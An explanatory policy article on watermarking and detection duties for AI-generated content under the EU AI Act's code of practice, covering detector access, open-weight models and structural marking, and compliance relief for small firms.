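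The legal part of this argument fails under the Commission's reading of Article 50(2), which requires a means of detection as well as a mark. The security part is sound, but outside researchers need the same access as attackers to find out whether a watermark works. Nemecek and colleagues argue that detectors should report scores for this reason. Otherwise the public must rely on the provider's claims about how well the mark survives editing. They also mention watermarks that anyone can verify with a public key but cannot forge.

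The final code still requires free detectors, with limited exceptions for smaller providers. The general public must have access to detectors for content it may encounter. Results must show whether they are based on metadata, a watermark or something else, and people can download a signed copy. Signatories must delete submitted content immediately after the check. They may replace a detector only with one that works at least as well and still recognises older content. If they withdraw a detector they developed themselves without replacing it, they hand it over to the authorities.

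Google wanted confidence scores dropped, and the final code does not mention them. The first draft had required them, and the second had asked for an indication of confidence where technically feasible. Leaving them out gives attackers less information, but a reader may not learn whether a passage barely crossed the threshold or cleared it easily.

The second draft made forensic detection optional, and the final code kept it optional because its drafters did not consider the technology mature enough to meet the quality requirements. Signatories that offer it may restrict the results to verified experts.

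They may do the same with detectors for watermarks in free-form text, while these remain less reliable and may produce misleading results. The restriction is meant to be temporary. On the day the transition period ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had generated a text. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, told Byrne he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

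Given the error rates for short and edited texts, there are good reasons to keep these detectors from people who would take every flag as proof. But the experts entitled to access include the media, law enforcement and educational institutions, which can do serious harm by acting on a false positive. For example, a university could check a student's essay with a detector the student is not allowed to use.

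## Open-weight models and smaller providers

Many companies sell generative AI products built on models they did not train. For example, one company trains a model, a second builds an app around it and sells the app under its own name, and a third uses the app to make advertisements. The marking duty falls on the second company, but the first controls how the model generates its output.

The first draft assigned part of the marking and detection work to model providers. Signatories that also provided generative models had to build marking into them before release (Measure 1.4) and have a detector ready by then (Measure 2.2). Measure 1.3 covered open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run. Their developers had to encode a watermark in the weights during training, which Bontcheva and colleagues called structural marking.

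Open-weight models needed their own rule because the developer does not run them. When a developer hosts a model, the watermarking software runs on the developer's servers, where customers cannot remove it. Someone who downloads the weights chooses the software that runs the model and can delete the code that applies the watermark, so the watermark survives only if the weights themselves produce it.

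### Marks inside the weights

A developer can train a text watermark into a model by running the model with watermarking software, collecting a large amount of the marked text, and training the model on it. The model learns to choose words in the pattern the software produced, and eventually does so without the software. Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford University showed in 2023 that language models can learn watermarks this way. For images, a developer can retrain the last part of the generator, which turns its internal numbers into pixels, so that every picture comes out marked.

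The first draft's glossary describes the security of such a mark in a downloadable model as "inherently limited", because the key is distributed with the model, at least implicitly. Even without a separate key file, the weights encode the rule for choosing words, so anyone who has them can generate unlimited marked text, study the pattern, and learn to avoid or imitate it. An imitator could add the mark to an article that a person wrote and make it look like the model's work.

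People can also damage the mark without meaning to, because they routinely modify open-weight models in three ways:

- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on new material, for instance to improve its Finnish or its legal vocabulary.
- **Merging** combines the weights of several related models, often by averaging them.
- **Quantisation** stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. The rounding wipes out some of the small changes that make up the mark.

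Merging a marked model with unmarked ones can weaken the mark. Suppose, as a simplification, that the mark consists of small shifts in the weights and that the signal in the text is proportional to those shifts. Averaging the marked model with one related unmarked model then halves the signal. The length of text a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the signal, so a detector that needed 200 tokens would now need 800. Averaging with three unmarked models leaves a quarter of the signal, and the detector would need 3,200 tokens.

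Experiments have also produced discouraging results. Gu and colleagues found that their models lost the learned watermark after further training on ordinary text. In 2025, Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested existing watermarking methods for open-weight language models against fine-tuning, merging and quantisation, and concluded that the methods were not durable. Even WITNESS, a human rights organisation that wanted to keep structural marking, accepted that current techniques do not fully resist aggressive fine-tuning or merging.

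### Whether the law reaches models

The Act's wording suggests that model developers have no marking duty. Article 50(2) places the duty on "providers of AI systems, including general-purpose AI systems". Article 53, which separately regulates developers of general-purpose models, contains no marking duty.

Article 2(12) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5, on prohibited practices, or Article 50, which contains the marking duty. The duty therefore still applies to open-source systems, but the exemption cannot extend it to weights published on their own.

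In the second draft, Bontcheva and colleagues made model-level marking voluntary because it went beyond the Act, and they dropped the separate measure on structural marking. Google still objected that the code had no legal basis even for encouraging model-level marking, since the code's purpose under the Act is to help implement Article 50. Google acknowledged that recital 133, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says marking techniques can be implemented at the level of the model. The recital is a reasonable basis for a recommendation, though too weak to support an obligation.

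### The dispute over structural marking

WITNESS urged the drafters to restore Measure 1.3. Without it, WITNESS argued, commercial products would carry marks, but individuals who use open weights informally, including people who deliberately spread disinformation, would have no obligation at any point in the chain. It proposed that developers mark base models during training, that people who fine-tune them preserve the marks where feasible, and that hosting platforms make sure the models they distribute keep their marks or receive new ones. It argued that marking would still create some friction despite its technical weaknesses.

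The gap exists, but it is narrower in law than WITNESS suggests. Under Article 2(10), the Act's obligations for deployers do not apply to individuals engaged in purely personal, non-professional activity. A hobbyist who shares a finished system may also escape obligations, because inno3's *Open Source and AI* explains that making a system available on the market requires a commercial activity, whether paid or free. But a group that runs a disinformation campaign is hardly engaged in purely personal activity, so it would be a deployer and would have to label its deepfakes. The European Commission applies this duty even to deployers outside the EU who post deepfakes on the open internet. Such a group will presumably ignore the duty, which is why WITNESS wants a mark that does not depend on the user's cooperation.

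Structural marking would not do much against that group either. Its members could remove the mark by fine-tuning, use an older model, or choose one from a developer that had not signed the code. The measure would have worked better on people who run a model unmodified and do not intend to deceive anyone. Their pictures and texts also circulate without context, so marking them would have some value, but this is a smaller benefit than WITNESS claimed.

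Google's practical objection was that model-level marks are less robust and degrade output quality more than marks added by the finished system. It said this had been demonstrated but gave no figures. It also feared that downstream firms would come to rely on experimental techniques, and it expected the market to supply model-level marking if such marking proved useful.

The criticism of robustness applies to marks trained into a model's weights. It applies less well if "model-level" includes watermarks that the developer's software adds while the model generates, because Google's own SynthID-Text works that way. For text, a firm that uses somebody else's model over the internet often has no good alternative to the developer's watermark. It receives finished sentences and cannot influence the choice of each word, so it would have to reword the text to add a watermark, which may make the text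 worse.

### What remains in the final code

The final code kept the second draft's approach to models and dropped a restriction on outside suppliers.

| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark encoded in open weights | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Marking at model level | Required before release | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Detector for the model's output | Required before release | Sharing it encouraged | Encouraged before release |
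| Use of outside marking tools | Supplier must accept responsibility and commit to demonstrating compliance | Supplier must follow the code and have demonstrated compliance | Allowed, but the signatory remains responsible |

The European Commission therefore asks little of a developer that releases only weights. It encourages developers to watermark at model level and to make the watermark easy to integrate into the products that others build. A developer can also sign the code for the model itself, which lets it show customers that its marking meets the standard. The commitments then apply to the model "as appropriate", but the code does not explain what they would mean for weights that users can alter.

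An open-source release that is a complete system has to meet the ordinary requirements, including two layers of marks where they apply. The developer can ship the software with marking switched on and only has to advise users in the documentation not to tamper with metadata. Signed metadata is weaker here because the software may have to include the signing key, which users could extract and use to sign whatever they like.

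A company that retrains such a system and offers it under its own name is responsible for the new version, so if its changes destroy a watermark, it has to restore the marking. The original provider stays responsible for the original system.

### What the draft eased for small firms

EU law defines a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) as a business with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. A small mid-cap enterprise (SMC) is too large to be an SME but has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet total of at most €129 million. Parent companies and other linked businesses count towards these totals, so a ten-person subsidiary of a large group is not an SME.

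The first draft's recitals promised both groups "simplified ways of compliance", but the measures mainly simplified administrative tasks. Signatories could scale documenting compliance, training staff, and helping users understand marks and detectors to their size and resources. Bontcheva and colleagues also recommended that providers reduce costs by choosing models that already mark their output, and encouraged them to use open standards.

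Although the Act makes allowance for cost, the draft held all providers, including small firms, to the same standard for the more expensive work of marking, free detection and quality testing.

The main relief for small firms was being able to use third-party tools, but the second draft let signatories rely only on suppliers that followed the code and had demonstrated compliance to the authorities. Google objected that this turned a voluntary code into a certification scheme for marking tools. It argued that suppliers that did not sign would lose customers, small providers might have to develop their own techniques at prohibitive cost, and a defect in one of the few approved tools could affect many products at once. It also considered the position of multi-member schemes such as C2PA unclear.

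The final code drops the restriction. This gives small firms more choice but leaves them to judge whether a tool is good enough. The second draft would have required the supplier to demonstrate that. A public list of assessed tools would help. The European Commission mentions a possible EU repository of recognised standards and technologies, but the code does not commit anyone to creating it.

### A ten-person firm

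Suppose a ten-person firm sells estate agents an app that writes descriptions of homes and adds furniture to photographs of empty rooms. The app uses another company's models over the internet. The firm sells the app under its own name, so the firm is the provider, and it has signed the final code.

For the descriptions, the firm can rely on the model developer's watermark, if there is one. It has to make sure the watermark is turned on, since OpenAI, for example, leaves that choice to customers who use its API. Descriptions shorter than 200 tokens need no watermark. But if the app turns a longer description into a PDF brochure, the text counts as containerised and also needs signed metadata. The firm has to sign the file because the developer supplied only the text.

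The photographs may arrive with both metadata and a watermark. If the app shrinks them and adds the agency's logo, it creates new files, so the firm must attach valid metadata again. The firm should also check that the watermark is still readable.

The firm can direct people to the developer's detector instead of building its own, but that detector must cover every technique the firm uses. The public must have access to the detector for the photographs, because anyone looking for a home may see them. If the text and photographs come from different developers, the firm may need two detectors. If a developer shuts its detector down, the firm has to find a replacement that still recognises older listings, which may be impossible without that developer's key.

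The firm can use the developer's test results and documentation. These will probably describe the output as it leaves the model, whereas the code calls for tests in conditions that represent real use. The firm could fill that gap by testing a sample of finished brochures and resized photographs. If the marks are inadequate, the market surveillance authority can hold the firm responsible, whatever the developer promised.

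If the firm ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it would have more control but also more work. It could watermark text during generation, for example with the open-source version of SynthID-Text, but it would have to arrange the detector and tests itself. If it fine-tuned the model, earlier test results might no longer apply. The code reduces the paperwork for open-source marking tools, because the firm only has to record that it uses them and add any information that is not already public.

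### The cost of running a detector

The final code's most specific financial relief depends on the number of users rather than staff or turnover, so a large company could qualify and a very small one could be excluded. A signatory whose generative AI system has fewer than 1,000,000 monthly users may charge for its detector if the detector is expensive to run and a single user makes an unreasonably large number of requests. The fee must be reasonable, fair and proportionate to the operating costs.

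The following always have free access, however many requests they make:

- market surveillance authorities, other regulators and law enforcement
- the media, fact-checkers and trusted flaggers (organisations with official status for reporting illegal content online)
- independent researchers, and educational and research institutions
- civil society organisations

These are also the organisations most likely to check content in bulk, so the fee may not raise much money. Online platforms and companies that sell checking services are the most likely to pay it.

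Small firms raised concerns about cost before the code was final. Clifford Chance's *Making AI transparency work* (2026) reports on an industry roundtable that the law firm held with Amazon's support. The companies taking part included Black Forest Labs, Colossyan, Photoroom and Synthesia, which make image or video tools. They discussed the second draft, which had already dropped structural marking, so their complaints do not concern it. They worried about the computing power, infrastructure and staff time that several layers of marking would require, particularly for SMEs and fast-growing young companies. They also worried about how to integrate models from other suppliers. Many thought SMEs would struggle to keep up with the testing and monitoring duties as they grew. The briefing gives no cost estimates, so it is difficult to judge how heavy the burden would be.

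The participants wanted the code to set outcomes instead of prescribing watermarks, and to make testing voluntary. The final code did neither, but Black Forest Labs still signed the provider section.
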